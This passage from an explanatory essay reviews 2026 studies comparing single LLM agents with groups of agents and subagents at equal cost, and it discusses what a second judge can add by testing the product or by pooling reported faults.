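Several agents also cost more than one, so a fair comparison should give a single agent the same budget. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine published studies on this basis. In 123 comparisons, a group of communicating agents had beaten a single attempt by one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the group was compared with several independent attempts combined, usually by a vote. Against such combined attempts, or with matched budgets, the groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average.

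One of those studies had five agents answer and then debate their answers. A single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, and a vote on the five initial answers was right 74.7% of the time. The debate took extra work and was right only 71.5% of the time, which was better than a single attempt but worse than the vote.

Other 2026 comparisons found similar results. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that one agent matched or beat several on questions that require a chain of facts, when both were allowed the same number of reasoning tokens. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) studied automated code review, which is closer to judging a product, and found that single agents performed about as well as groups of specialised ones, and sometimes better.

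Agents building a whole program can divide the work, but they can't choose finished code by majority vote, as they can with answers to a question. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single agent with a main agent that could delegate to subagents. The tasks were 30 drawn at random from ProgramBench and 30 from NL2Repo, where agents build Python libraries from written specifications. Delegation raised the hidden-test pass rate by only 1 to 5 percentage points and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

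Subagents helped more on hard tasks, partly because the single agent stopped as soon as its own checks passed. On atlas, a tool for managing database schemas, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the hidden tests alone and 77% with subagents. Lyu and colleagues then also told a single agent to try every command and option of the original program before building, record the results, and check them all before finishing. That agent passed 75% and cost much less than using subagents.

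The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% on atlas by itself, and subagents added only two points. As in Rajasekaran's experience with Opus 4.6, the stronger model did some of the work that an additional agent had previously done.

Lyu and colleagues also prevented agents from stopping early, which is relevant to whether Factory's harness needed its separate validator or only more persistence. On three hard tasks, they told each agent to continue whenever it stopped, for up to 20 hours. A single agent that stayed in one conversation tended to make small edits that achieved little. Agents that were periodically restarted with an empty conversation made faster early progress on all three tasks. On one task, with the newer model, the restarted agent also ended with a clearly better result.

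Subagents still had an advantage in some of these long runs. At equal cost, they overtook the single agent late in the run unless their code broke. The advantage was clearest on a program that the single agent had written almost entirely in one file, and it shrank or reversed where the single agent had divided its code into modules. These results are suggestive at best, since they come from only three tasks, chosen because single agents did badly on them. An extended run with subagents cost about $500 on average, compared with less than $20 for an ordinary run.

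The controller that Dahal and colleagues built also needed a high call limit to outperform direct control. With Opus 4.8 on ProgramBench, it passed 56.6% of tests at a limit of 400 model calls, compared with 62.7% under direct control. At a limit of 1,200 calls, it passed 67.2%, compared with 65.3%. Equal limits did not mean equal work, because GPT-5.5 under direct control stopped after using only about 18% of the larger limit. Making more calls was not sufficient either, since Opus 4.8 under direct control roughly doubled its calls when the limit rose but gained fewer than three percentage points.

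### What another judge can contribute

The equal-cost comparisons count against adding agents by default, but a second judge with different evidence can still contribute something that the first could not work out by thinking longer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows mathematically that if every agent has the same evidence, no message between them can add information about the right answer. A real model may still benefit from discussion, because it has not worked out everything that its evidence implies, but it could also work out more by thinking longer alone.

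A judge can get such evidence by using the product. Three judges that read the code for the club's app may all conclude that it sends cancellation emails, but a fourth that cancels a booking and checks the inbox will find out whether it does. Rajasekaran's evaluator found the faults in the game maker by trying it. One agent could test its own work this way, as the atlas result suggests, so the benefit comes more from testing than from the number of agents.

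A new judge also reads the request without the builder's earlier decisions in its context. This may help it notice a requirement that the builder dropped early on, but the judge may not know why the builder made a choice and may ask for changes that the client has already ruled out.

When judges do make different mistakes, a majority vote can discard a fault that only one of them noticed. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of noticing that the email is missing. Two or more will notice it half the time, so a vote is no better than one reviewer, but at least one will notice it 87.5% of the time. A harness that collects every reported fault would therefore catch more omissions than one that counts votes on whether the app is finished.

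Collecting every reviewer's reports also brings in more false alarms. If each of three reviewers independently has a 10% chance of reporting a fault that doesn't exist, at least one will do so 27% of the time, while a majority will do so about 3% of the time. An agent can check a specific claim, such as a missing cancellation email, by cancelling a test booking and seeing whether the email arrives. A complaint that the calendar feels cluttered is harder to check. A builder that tries to satisfy every such complaint may never stop, or may make the app worse, as happened with some of Rajasekaran's web pages.

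A varied panel could also find questions for the client. If the judges' reviews differ on whether members should see who has booked a room, the harness can send the question to the secretary. But judges trained on similar software will often make the same assumption, and then the secretary won't be asked. They might all approve a sign-in page because most booking apps have one, even if many of the club's members would refuse to use it.
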